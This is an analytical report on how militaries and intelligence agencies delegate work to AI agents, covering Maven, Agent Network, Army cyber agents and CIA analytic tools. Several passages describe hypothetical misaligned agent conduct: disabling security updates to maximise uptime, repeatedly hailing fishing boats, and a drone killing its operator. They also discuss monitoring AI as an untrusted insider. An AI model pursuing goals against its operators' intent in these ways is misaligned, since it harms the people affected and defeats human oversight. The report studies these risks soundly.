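# AI agents in defence and intelligence: uses, risks of delegation, and the case for international agreement before deployment

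## What is an AI agent, and what is an agential risk?

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that receives a goal, chooses the steps towards it and carries them out with software tools, with little human input at each step. Armed forces and intelligence agencies are delegating a growing share of their analysis, planning, cyber operations and targeting to such systems. Delegation means giving a system the authority to make judgements or take actions that were previously left to a person. In *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI*, a paper from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), Rickli and Knappe (2026) expect agents to help militaries act faster and cope with more data than their analysts can read. They also warn that an agent may do things its operators never intended, and they want governments to reduce that risk before armed forces deploy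 agents at scale.

Two American institutions come up often in this field. The Department of Defense is the US defence ministry, which has also called itself the Department of War since 2025. The intelligence community is the group of US agencies that collect and analyse intelligence, including the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the intelligence arms of the Department of Defense. The two overlap, and the NSA (2026) describes itself as both a combat support agency of the department and an element of the intelligence community.

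### From language model to agent

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to produce more text. In a chatbot, the model answers a question and stops, and the answer changes something in the world only if a person acts on it.

An agent is a larger program built around the same kind of model. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate co-wrote with the NSA and other American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, lists the parts as the model itself, external tools, outside sources of data, a memory and a planning workflow. One of its sample goals, "minimise downtime for this server", specifies the result but leaves the agent to work out the method.

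In an invented example, a navy runs an agent that watches shipping in a contested strait to identify any vessel that could threaten the main sea lane. A freighter's transponder, the radio device that broadcasts a ship's name and position, goes silent. The program passes this fact to the model along with the goal and the notes in its memory. The model plans to look up the ship's owner and past voyages, fetch the latest satellite image, and compare it with the radar track. The program runs the first query and returns the result, which shows that the freighter went silent twice last month near an undersea cable. The model then drops the rest of the plan and requests a drone flight over the ship, although no programmer wrote a rule about freighters that go silent near cables. This loop of choice, action and feedback continues until the model marks the task as finished or somebody stops it.

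The database query only reads information, while the drone flight puts an aircraft over somebody else's ship. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 agent tools, similarly separates "perception" tools from "action" tools and treats the move from perception to action as raising the risk.

The FAA's *Automation* (2003), part of a design standard from the US aviation regulator, defines automation as a device or system independently performing a function that a human used to carry out. By that definition, military automation is decades old and predates AI agents. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, gives the example of the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, which the United States developed in the late 1980s to optimise the transport of personnel and supplies. Many countries also have defensive weapons that respond automatically to incoming munitions. But each of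 these systems does one job, which its designers chose in advance.

Machine planning is not new either. Rickli and Knappe point to STRIPS and NOAH, early programs that worked out sequences of actions by manipulating symbols. They regard agents built on language models as new because these agents can pursue complex goals in many different settings without explicit programming for each scenario. This ability appeals to militaries, which cannot list every situation beforehand, but it also makes an agent hard to check because testers cannot list them either.

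### Degrees of delegation

An agent's autonomy, meaning how much it may do without asking, is separate from its capability. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers can set an agent's autonomy deliberately, whatever its abilities. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. Their scale has five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales back to the ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for the remote control of undersea vehicles.

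For military and intelligence work, four degrees of autonomy are enough: the system informs, recommends, acts unless a person vetoes it, or acts alone. In the strait, an agent that only informs shows the watch officer the silent freighter and its history, and the officer works out what to do. An agent that recommends also ranks the options. It might put a drone flight first, a radio call second and a patrol boat third, but nothing happens until the officer picks one. This is called decision support, where AI ranks, recommends or drafts and a person formally decides.

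At the next degree of autonomy, the officer's silence counts as consent. The screen shows that a drone will launch in ninety seconds unless the officer presses a button. An officer who is too busy with another ship to respond has in effect approved the flight. When the agent acts alone, it launches the drone, hails the freighter and sends the patrol boat to intercept it, and the officer learns of these actions afterwards from the log.

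Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) popularised a similar vocabulary for weapons. A human is "in the loop" if the weapon can select targets and deliver force only on a human command, "on the loop" if an operator oversees the weapon and can override it, and "out of the loop" if the weapon needs no human input at all. Human Rights Watch also warned that supervision can be so limited that a human on the loop is effectively out of it. This warning applies well beyond weapons. A system's degree of autonomy in practice may differ from the one in its manual, because ninety seconds may be enough time for an operator to review a decision about one freighter but not decisions about forty.

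One agent can also work at different degrees of delegation for different actions. The navy might let it query databases freely, launch drones subject to a veto, and call up a patrol boat only on an officer's order. An autonomous weapon system, which selects and engages targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it, is a special case of delegation. The strait agent carries no weapon, but at the highest degree of delegation it could start a confrontation between two navies.

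### The dispute over what counts as "agentic"

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no widely accepted definition of an AI agent, and even leading developers stress different properties. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic calls a system an agent if a language model directs its own process and use of tools.

Rickli and Knappe adopt a description of agentic AI as autonomous systems that pursue complex goals with minimal human intervention. They treat agency as a matter of degree, which rises with the complexity of the environment and the goal, the system's adaptability, and its independence from supervision. Feng and colleagues separate agency from autonomy, so an agent that has many tools but stops for approval at every turn has high agency and low autonomy. The same agent would rank lower on Rickli and Knappe's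 scale of agency because it depends on supervision.

*Lost in Definition*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that disagreement over what counts as an AI agent undermines the way governments buy, test and oversee these systems. It describes agentic AI, as the term is commonly used, as systems that can plan, act and operate across multiple steps with limited human supervision. The brief compares leading firms' definitions on seven features: autonomy, reliance on a language model, learning, memory, planning, collaboration and perception. Autonomy is the only feature that all the firms require, and they define it differently. IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots, while the consultancy McKinsey appears to include them.

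CSIS is concerned about the use of this vocabulary in contracts. A defence buyer who asks only for "agentic capabilities" may receive a relabelled chatbot, or a system with more freedom to act than the buyer realised. Testers cannot hold products to a common standard if a simple script and an autonomous planning system carry the same label. Oversight officials may not know which legal review applies.

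Rickli and Knappe offer some evidence of the relabelling, which they call "agent washing". They cite a 2025 estimate that only about 130 of the thousands of self-proclaimed agentic AI vendors offered real applications. CSIS uses hypothetical cases to illustrate the more dangerous error, in which a military unknowingly buys too much autonomy.

Lassiter and Bent would reduce the confusion by organising existing tests around five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and coherence over time. CSIS would instead classify a system by where it sits in an organisation's workflow, what it may start without approval, and who is responsible when it acts. The strait agent's software can be identical at all four degrees of delegation, and it would get the same score on a capability test each time, but under CSIS's approach the navy would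 have four different systems to approve. A navy needs the tests to learn whether the agent can do the job, but it cannot use them to determine how much authority to delegate.

### Agential risk

In this report, agential risk is the risk that arises because an AI system chooses and pursues courses of action itself. "Chooses" means only that the software selects one of many possible next steps and that nobody specified the selection in advance, so the word does not imply that the software has a mind.

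The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent tasked with maximising a system's uptime, which might disable security updates because they require a reboot. Every component works and no one has given a malicious order, but the agent pursues its goal in a way its operators would have forbidden if they had thought of it. In the strait, an agent whose goal is to keep the number of unidentified vessels low might hail fishing boats repeatedly until they leave the area. Such behaviour may result from misalignment, where the system pursues an objective other than the intended one, or from adversarial compromise, where an opponent has changed the system's behaviour through its data, inputs or supply chain.

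In the best-known military story of this kind, a drone kills its operator, who is about to call off its strike. Reports in 2023 said this had happened in a US Air Force simulation, but Rickli and Knappe note that the Air Force later confirmed it was only a thought experiment.

Malfunction is different from agential risk. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives the example of an agent running a power grid that lacks the information that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads the line and burns it out. The paper classes this as a mistake. This case is hard to distinguish from that of the uptime agent, since both systems selected an action that did harm. One way to distinguish them is to ask whether better information would have prevented the harm. An accurate maintenance record would have saved the transmission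 line, whereas more information about the server would only have helped the uptime agent avoid reboots more thoroughly.

In human misuse, the system does what its user wants, and the user wants to cause harm. Rickli and Knappe cite a case that Anthropic made public, in which attackers used agentic AI to orchestrate autonomous cyber attacks.

Structural risk comes from the situation that a technology creates between competitors, and it can grow even if every machine works and nobody means harm. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) give the example of the railways of 1914. On one prominent reading of the First World War, which historians still debate, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, even though the trains ran as intended. They see a similar pressure in a remark by Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary,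 who thought the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage from machine speed. If two navies in the strait each delegate more because the other has, fixing one navy's agent leaves most of the danger in place.

Some reports group these risks differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the heading "malfunctions" for both systems that fail and systems that behave in unexpected and harmful ways. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) likewise groups poor performance, unreliability and misalignment as "agent failure". *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), by contrast, gives agentic AI its own category, on the grounds that systems which break down goals and use tools create risks that passive prediction systems do not.

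The best reason for separating these risks comes from Shah and colleagues, who sort risks by what would reduce them. Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged deployment, works well against mistakes. For a misaligned system, they propose an approach from computer security that treats the AI as an untrusted insider, with limited access and constant monitoring, though neither remedy does much about an arms race.

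Shah and colleagues accept that real cases will often be mixed. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, go further and expect most risks to combine several causes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account of the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018 shows how commercial pressure can contribute to what looks like a technical failure. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would look bad beside competitors' cars.

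The term "agential risk" also has an older meaning in the study of existential risks, the events that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Phil Torres (2016), who now publishes as Émile P. Torres, argued in *Agential Risks* that scholars had studied dangerous technologies in detail but neglected the agents who might use them. *Agential Risks* counted any entity able to choose its own actions as an agent, listed superintelligent AI first, and covered catastrophes that agents cause by error as well as by intent. Most of the discussion, though, concerned people, such as lone attackers and ecoterrorists. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023) uses a narrower definition, limited to agents who are willing to destroy the world and gain the technology to do it. The agent in that literature is usually a person with a weapon, whereas the agent that matters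 for defence and intelligence agencies is the AI system to which they have delegated work.

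## What are armed forces delegating to AI?

The US Department of Defense set up Project Maven in April 2017 because it had more drone video than its trained analysts could watch. Aircraft over Iraq and Afghanistan sometimes filmed around the clock, and some of the footage was never reviewed. Maven's engineers developed computer-vision software that finds and labels possible targets in the images. Google helped at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-integration company, became the main industry partner. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* distinguishes the programme from its best-known product, the Maven Smart System, a platform on which staff can find a target, choose a weapon and order the strike. Over nine years, the programme has grown from sorting video to covering most of the steps between the video and a strike.

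On 9 January 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. His memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), created seven "Pace-Setting Projects", each with a single leader, monthly progress reports and a first demonstration due within six months. Three concern fighting. Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting with and against AI. Ender's Foundry speeds up military simulation. Agent Network develops AI agents for "battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the steps of an attack: finding a target, choosing a weapon, striking and checking the result.

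Two more projects fall under intelligence. Open Arsenal aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Project Grant concerns deterrence, but Hegseth's one-line description of it ("dynamic pressure with interpretable results") doesn't explain how it works. Another two projects are for office work. GenAI.mil is a portal to commercial language models, and Enterprise Agents is meant to produce the department's playbook for building and deploying agents.

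Besides ordering changes to testing and contract terms, Hegseth told the department's AI office to get the newest commercial models to the forces within 30 days of their public release. He wrote that the department must treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", which amounts to accepting some misalignment in order to move faster. He gave no estimate of either risk, but argued that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and that speed wins. This argument is plausible for software that drafts travel forms, since a clerk can easily correct a bad draft. It needs far more support for kill chain execution, where a mistake may be irreversible, and Hegseth did not distinguish between the two in his memorandum.

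Eleven months later, the American programmes stood at very different stages.

| Function | Programme | Stage in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | GenAI.mil | In daily use |
| Logistics | Applications on the Maven Smart System | In use since the Iran war began |
| Cyber defence | Army Cyber Command's agents | At work on the Army's network under supervision |
| Cyber defence | Project Griffin | Pilot, at the contract stage |
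| Planning | Thunderforge | In use at two commands, according to a promotional notice |
| Targeting | Maven Smart System | In use in combat |
| Targeting | Agent Network | Launched in June, extent of use unclear |
| Weapons | LUCAS attack drones | In use in combat, degree of autonomy unclear |
| Weapons | Autonomous Warfare Command | Proposed |

### Office work and logistics

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI portal, is open to all of its roughly three million military and civilian staff. It launched with Google's Gemini in December 2025 and added ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August 2026. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) describes the ChatGPT version as a tool for unclassified paperwork in planning, policy, logistics and administration, including travel forms. The model produces a draft, and the person who asked for it decides whether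 to use it.

In September 2026 James Mazol, a senior research official, told a conference that 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil and that about half a million used generative AI almost every day. He said the department had only about 80,000 users of such tools when the second Trump administration began (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). That same week, Graham (2026) reported a larger number from a top defence official in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. Weekly users cannot exceed total users, so at least one of the figures is out of date or counts something else. On either figure, more than half of the workforce has tried the portal. Neither figure measures how much the portal helps, and officials have a reason to advertise high usage because Hegseth's strategy makes it one of the main grounds for future funding.

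Staff have also built about 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil. It is unclear how many choose their own steps. Some may only be saved instructions for filling in a form, which are closer to a chatbot. Even simple agents are hard to supervise in such numbers. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, an intelligence security official at the department says that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge.

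The clearest example in logistics comes from Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo for the whole US military. When the Iran war began in February 2026, the command put data scientists next to the officers on the floor of its operations centre. An officer would describe a problem, and the data scientists had 24 hours to produce a working prototype. They built about 33 applications in the first two weeks, according to Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer (Vincent, 2026, *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*).

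One of these tools read incoming State Department cables and summarised those likely to affect the command, for instance by restricting its use of bases or airspace. The team then gave it each day's data on aircraft and cargo. Every morning the commander could ask about the past 24 hours and learn in about fifteen seconds what had moved and how much of it was late. Four or five people used to spend hours on the same summary. The commander still decides what to do about a late shipment, but he now relies on the tool's summary and will not notice what it leaves out unless somebody checks the data.

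The command runs these applications on the Maven Smart System. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) reports that the department now uses the system for data on force readiness, supply chains and budgets, as well as for targeting. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief AI officer, said in September that the department was "really good" at tactical uses but not at connecting its supply chains, all the way back to the manufacturers, to prepare for a war of 90 or 180 days.

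### Cyber defence

An automated cyber attack can move faster than the analyst who has to stop it, which gives commanders a reason to let AI respond to attacks as well as warn of them. In April 2026, US Army Cyber Command set up a small team, Task Force Lexington, to build agents for jobs such as data engineer and exploitation analyst. By October the task force had mapped out an all-agent version of a Cyber Protection Team, the kind of unit that defends military networks. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) reports the procedure described by Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command. The agents first train in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no damage. Human operators check their work, retrain them, and over time let them into the Army's part of the Pentagon's live network. The operators continue to check each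 agent's work there before it moves on to the next task.

Eubank treats each agent like a human operator with basic permissions, and he plans to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time". He said none of the agents had yet strayed. This is encouraging, but it is the commander's own account. The agents also had narrow jobs and close supervision, and he intends to relax both.

Project Griffin, another Army programme, would delegate more. Its agents would read data from sensors across the Army's networks and carry out defensive actions themselves, such as changing a firewall or patching a vulnerability. People would set the rules beforehand and step in afterwards, instead of approving each action. The Army has asked for a master kill switch, an undo function and an automatic audit trail, according to SC Media's *Army seeks AI agents for cyber defense amid evolving threats* (2026). An undo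 function can restore a firewall setting, but by then a unit may have spent hours without a link to its headquarters. The Army also sees a danger that attackers could target the agents. *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (Lawrence, 2026) reports one official's warning that vulnerable agents roaming the network would leave the Army more exposed than before. The Army received more than 100 proposals and planned to announce two awards in mid-October 2026.

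Documents cited in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) show that the Army is also trying to deploy autonomous agents to hack its adversaries. They do not establish that such agents have attacked anyone.

### Planning and targeting

A planning staff analyses a mission, drafts several courses of action and tests them, often in a simulation, before a commander picks one. Thunderforge, a programme of the US Defense Innovation Unit, uses agents for this work at Pacific Command and European Command. Building a simulation scenario traditionally takes weeks of specialist coding, and the agents are supposed to do it in hours. In one test, planning teams finished their mission analysis 36 per cent faster than control groups, with equal or better quality.

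These figures may be unreliable because they appear in *Media Monitor* (2026), a notice that promotes an eBook by the AI company Scale AI and attributes the test to an unnamed research organisation. The test also measured teams of people, so at best it supports using AI to help planners, not delegating the planning to an agent.

Armed forces have used AI longest for targeting. At Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, the Maven Smart System combines data from many sources on a single map. It drew on 179 sources in 2024 and has added many since. When computer vision detects a possible target in live satellite or drone footage, a yellow box appears around it. The user selects the target, and the software proposes aircraft or other weapons that could hit it and ranks them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result,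 all on the same platform. People are still responsible for confirming that the label is right, choosing the target and weapon, and giving the order, but the software strongly influences what they look at first.

The best public measure of the efficiency gain comes from exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. About 20 people using the Maven Smart System matched the performance of the targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 people. The smaller team also has about a hundredth as many people who could question a target.

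Language models, added later, let an analyst question the system in ordinary English, look for patterns across thousands of detections, and suggest courses of action. According to an anonymous official in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, cited by CSIS, they made targeting five times faster, on top of the tenfold increase from computer vision. Until 2026 these functions used Anthropic's Claude. The department then fell out with Anthropic over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons and ordered its contractors to remove Claude. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, admitted that the department had relied on a single AI vendor and could not easily switch on another model in its classified systems. A military that delegates work to a commercial model therefore also depends on the company that supplies it.

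The Department of War launched Agent Network in June 2026 with its Pacific, Southern and European commands, and with Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, as contractors. The network would add agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems without being asked and present options to commanders within seconds. In its announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the department says the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

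This description is more modest than the January memorandum's "kill chain execution". The two are compatible if execution means only that agents pass on data and orders after a commander has decided. Even then, Agent Network's agents do part of the selecting, although the system is formally decision support. An agent that reduces many reports to a few options discards the rest, and a busy commander will usually choose from the options shown.

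Some outsiders doubt that agents can do such work. Vishal Sikka, a former executive of the software company SAP, argues that a language model can perform only a limited number of operations for each token, or fragment of text, and so must make things up when a task demands more. This limit applies to a model working alone, and an agent can partly avoid it by handing hard calculations to ordinary software. Illia Pashkov, who edits a publication on AI agents, told Defense One that he had seen agents do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon. He is more worried about a confident agent that nobody supervises.

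### The Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces used the Maven Smart System from the first day. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS describes as ten times what was possible before the system existed. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Stanley credited the system with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Maven had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 in September.

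Besides Maven, the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by Air Force Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan, lists Lattice, software from the defence company Anduril that combines data from sensors. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command said AI cut the time it took to get intelligence on threats to the cockpit from twenty or thirty minutes to two or three seconds. This is probably the strongest case for speed in the war, because a crew could be killed if it learned of a missile battery half an hour late.

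Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, promised in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* notes that he did not name any AI systems. He made clear who had formal authority over each strike, but not how long an officer had to examine the target.

It is harder to judge whether the speed helped to win the war. Cooper says the United States achieved its military objectives in less than forty days. Yet by July he had reportedly told Washington that his list of targets was mostly exhausted, and in late November Iran was still striking American forces and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively under blockade. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, said that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.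 Despite the title, the former officials O'Connor consulted thought the software had largely done its job, which was to find targets and help strike them. People still had to judge whether striking those targets would end the war, and finding targets faster did not answer that question.

### Weapons

The war was also the first in which American forces launched their new one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves on impact. GovCIO Media quotes Cooper on the unit that launched them, Task Force Scorpion Strike, and DefenseScoop lists the LUCAS drone among the weapons first used in combat during the war. Neither account shows that the drones chose their own targets. A drone that picks out a vehicle from its own camera feed is an autonomous weapon system, whereas one that flies to coordinates set by a human planner chooses its target no more than a cruise missile does.

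The same ambiguity surrounds Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth proposed on 30 September 2026 to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent obtained a memorandum of 30 November that sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 for an initial operating capability (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A new combatant command needs legislation from Congress, but Owen West and Max Strasiser, the two officials behind the memorandum, wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing authorities if Congress does not act.

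West and Strasiser describe the command's mission as building and sustaining cheap "unmanned capabilities" in large numbers. A person may still pilot an unmanned aircraft by radio. The new command would change who buys and organises drones, and it could put far more of them into service, but the proposal does not specify how many decisions the drones would make.

### China, Ukraine and Israel

China published its national AI plan, which covered national security as well as the economy, in July 2017, three months after Project Maven began. In 2020 the Chinese leadership affirmed "intelligentization", the adoption of AI and other advanced technologies, as part of its programme to modernise the People's Liberation Army by 2035. According to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, China has rapidly adapted AI to strategic planning, training scenarios and the education of officers.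 For example, researchers at Xi'an Technological University used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate military simulations autonomously. Their aim resembles that of Ender's Foundry. However, a university experiment does not show what the army has fielded or which decisions Chinese commanders leave to software.

China and the United States differ more clearly in how their armed forces deal with AI companies. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" integrates the civilian AI sector with the military, and Chinese law compels companies to cooperate with state security organs on request. In the United States, Anthropic was able to refuse the Department of Defense's terms in 2026, although it lost its place in the department's systems as a result.

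Ukraine and Israel have used AI in combat for longer than the United States has used it in Iran. Ukraine combined commercial satellite images with classified intelligence in MetaConstellation, another Palantir product, to locate Russian troops and direct long-range strikes during the liberation of Kherson. Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems draw on satellite images, intercepted communications and drone footage to recommend targets. Like Maven, all three systems help with targeting.

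Such tools also spread between allies. NATO members use the Maven Smart System, and Brennan cites a report that Central Command used a similar tool to help Saudi Arabia develop targets against the Houthis in Yemen. The Belfer Center points out that smaller states can now license a commercial model instead of having to build their own.

### What the public cannot see

Most of the American figures come from officials who run the programmes or from companies that sell them, and they are counts of users, applications and targets. The rate at which officers reject recommendations, and their reasons, would better show what people still decide, but the officials quoted above did not give that rate. Hegseth's strategy also includes further projects in classified annexes.

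Information about who leads the US Defense Department's AI work became harder to find in the autumn of 2026. After President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office became the Super Intelligence Office and redesigned its website. The old site named nine leaders, including the director of the Maven Smart System, while the new one names two. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reported that in late November spokespeople would not confirm who was running Maven.

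Outside researchers have begun to study the results. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early American experiments with military AI in Somalia. Civilian harm increased after AI was introduced into targeting, and Shabibi found no evidence that the technology reduced it. The timing alone does not prove that AI caused the increase. The department could help settle such questions, but it has not released its inquiry into the strike that killed 156 civilians at a school in the Iranian city of Minab on the first day of the war. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the department on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that a military cannot tell whether its AI tools are making things better or worse if it does not assess the effects of the operations that use them.

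## What are intelligence agencies delegating to AI?

Intelligence work was a form of delegation long before AI. In *AI and Expertise*, published in the September 2026 issue of the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, Martin describes it as decision-makers handing over their senses and sense-making to a specialised service. A president cannot sit in on another government's cabinet meeting, so a CIA officer recruits somebody who can, and an analyst works out what the source's report means. When the analyst passes part of that job to an AI system, the president is relying on a second delegation and may not know about it.

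Intelligence agencies collect information, process it into a usable form, analyse it and report the results. Some also carry out covert and cyber operations. The use of AI is best established in processing and is now spreading to analysis and reporting.

### Collection and processing

The public knows least about the use of AI in collection. The CIA runs human sources, the NSA intercepts communications, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) works with satellite and aerial images. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), also in the CIA's journal, notes that earlier work on improving intelligence with AI focused on analysis. CIA Director John Ratcliffe said in June 2026 that a "technology-enabled search" had found an American airman shot down over Iran, but he did not say whether AI was involved.

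Some strategists want to merge the stages of intelligence work. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025) proposes teams of people and AI systems in which collection, analysis and distribution happen at the same time and adapt to one another. Such a team could redirect a satellite as soon as it found a gap in a half-written assessment. That would save time, but it could also mean that no person decides whether the gap is worth a satellite pass.

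Intelligence agencies have used AI to process material for years. According to the Aspen Institute (2024), the CIA uses it to sort, translate and transcribe material, and an internal platform, OSIRIS, uses a language model to summarise large volumes of open-source intelligence (material from public sources such as foreign news). The NSA has software that identifies speakers and translates more than 90 languages. This lets analysts triage millions of intercepted communications and look only at the relevant fraction, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it*. The Belfer Center's *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (2024) reports that the FBI uses AI to help evaluate and prioritise tips.

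The NSA wants to delegate more to AI, and its cybersecurity chief predicted in September 2026 that AI would do tasks that take days or weeks "much faster" (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). The NGA, which took over Project Maven's image-recognition work in 2023, listed more computing power for AI and more staff expertise among its priorities for 2025 (Albon 2025, *Geospatial-intelligence agency aims for more AI resources in 2025*). By June 2026 it was making AI and data management part of its core job expectations and retraining existing employees (Novelly 2026, *AI skills are becoming part of the hiring baseline*).

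Even in seemingly clerical tasks such as translation and sorting, nobody notices what the software leaves out unless the agency pays people to check a sample of what it rejected. Transportation Command's morning summary has the same problem.

### Analysis and reporting

On 9 April 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced at an event in Washington that the agency would build AI "coworkers" into its analysts' software (Defense One, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, 2026). The coworkers would flag trends, help draft key judgements, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's standards. Within a decade, he expected, the CIA would treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner", and its officers would manage teams of agents.

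Ellis promised that the coworker "won't do the thinking for our analysts". That is hard to reconcile with having it draft key judgements, which are a report's main conclusions and often the only part an official reads. An analyst can still reject the draft, but the draft narrows the choice in advance, as Agent Network's options do for a commander. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, also makes rejection less likely.

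He also said that the CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, which relays a Politico story, describes them as projects the agency tested in areas such as data processing and translation. The total is therefore weak evidence of how many tools analysts use every day or how much authority any of them has.

Ellis said the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Defense One reported only that AI generated it, whereas Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) described a report written with no human involvement. That could mean that nobody helped to draft it, or that nobody checked it before it went out, which would be a much larger delegation. Ellis's published remarks do not settle this, and the report's subject and readers are not public.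 Semafor also reported that Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, was already using AI in 2024.

The practice may have spread beyond a single report. According to The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, some AI-generated products reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement. If so, some US officials already receive AI-written intelligence that no analyst has properly examined.

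### Covert and cyber operations

In 2025 the CIA raised its covert hacking unit, the Center for Cyber Intelligence, to a full mission centre. Ellis said the change was already helping the agency deploy new tools and reach more of its priority targets. The Decoder reports that the centre will make greater use of AI. Neither account shows that an AI agent has chosen a target or carried out an intrusion by itself.

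Delegation is likely to grow in cyber operations because the stages of intelligence work already overlap there. The Cipher Brief describes the NSA and Cyber Command as collecting, analysing, deciding and acting continuously instead of in sequence. An agent that maps a foreign network to learn about it has also done most of the preparation for disrupting it, and the network's owner may be unable to tell whether the agent was sent to gather information or to disrupt the network. If the operation is covert, the government that sent the agent cannot easily explain that the agent made a mistake.

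The NSA also has a role in defence. It announced that its Super Intelligence Security Center helped issue guidance in October 2026 on preparing for AI-related incidents. The agency also has a key part in the government's voluntary programme for testing AI models and wants access to "all" of them, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The NSA has the expertise to do this testing, but it also breaks into foreign networks and can use any dangerous ability or weakness it finds in a model. This could give it a reason to keep some findings to itself.

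### Ratcliffe's case for speed

On 30 June 2026, at an Amazon Web Services conference in Washington, Ratcliffe made the agency's fullest public argument for moving fast. The argument in his prepared text, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit* (CIA, 2026), starts with procurement. Before his arrival, buying a new technology for the whole agency took as long as 24 months, and the security assessment took at least nine more. The product was often out of date before anyone could use it. The CIA now aims to complete most purchases within six months, and it made nearly 400 in half a year.

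He then argued more broadly that, because adversaries are adopting AI too and no approach is free of risk, the agency should "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go".

The complaint about procurement is convincing, since waiting three years for software is also dangerous. But Ratcliffe did not say how much of the time saved came from shorter security assessments. His broader claim also assumes that the agency will notice its errors in time to correct them. That is reasonable for a search tool that crashes, but a subtly wrong assessment may go unnoticed for years, because its readers act on it, circumstances change, and nobody can say what would have happened otherwise. In the same speech, Ratcliffe compared the capabilities of the newest models to "digital nuclear weapons". If that comparison is right, learning to handle them by trial and error would be dangerous.

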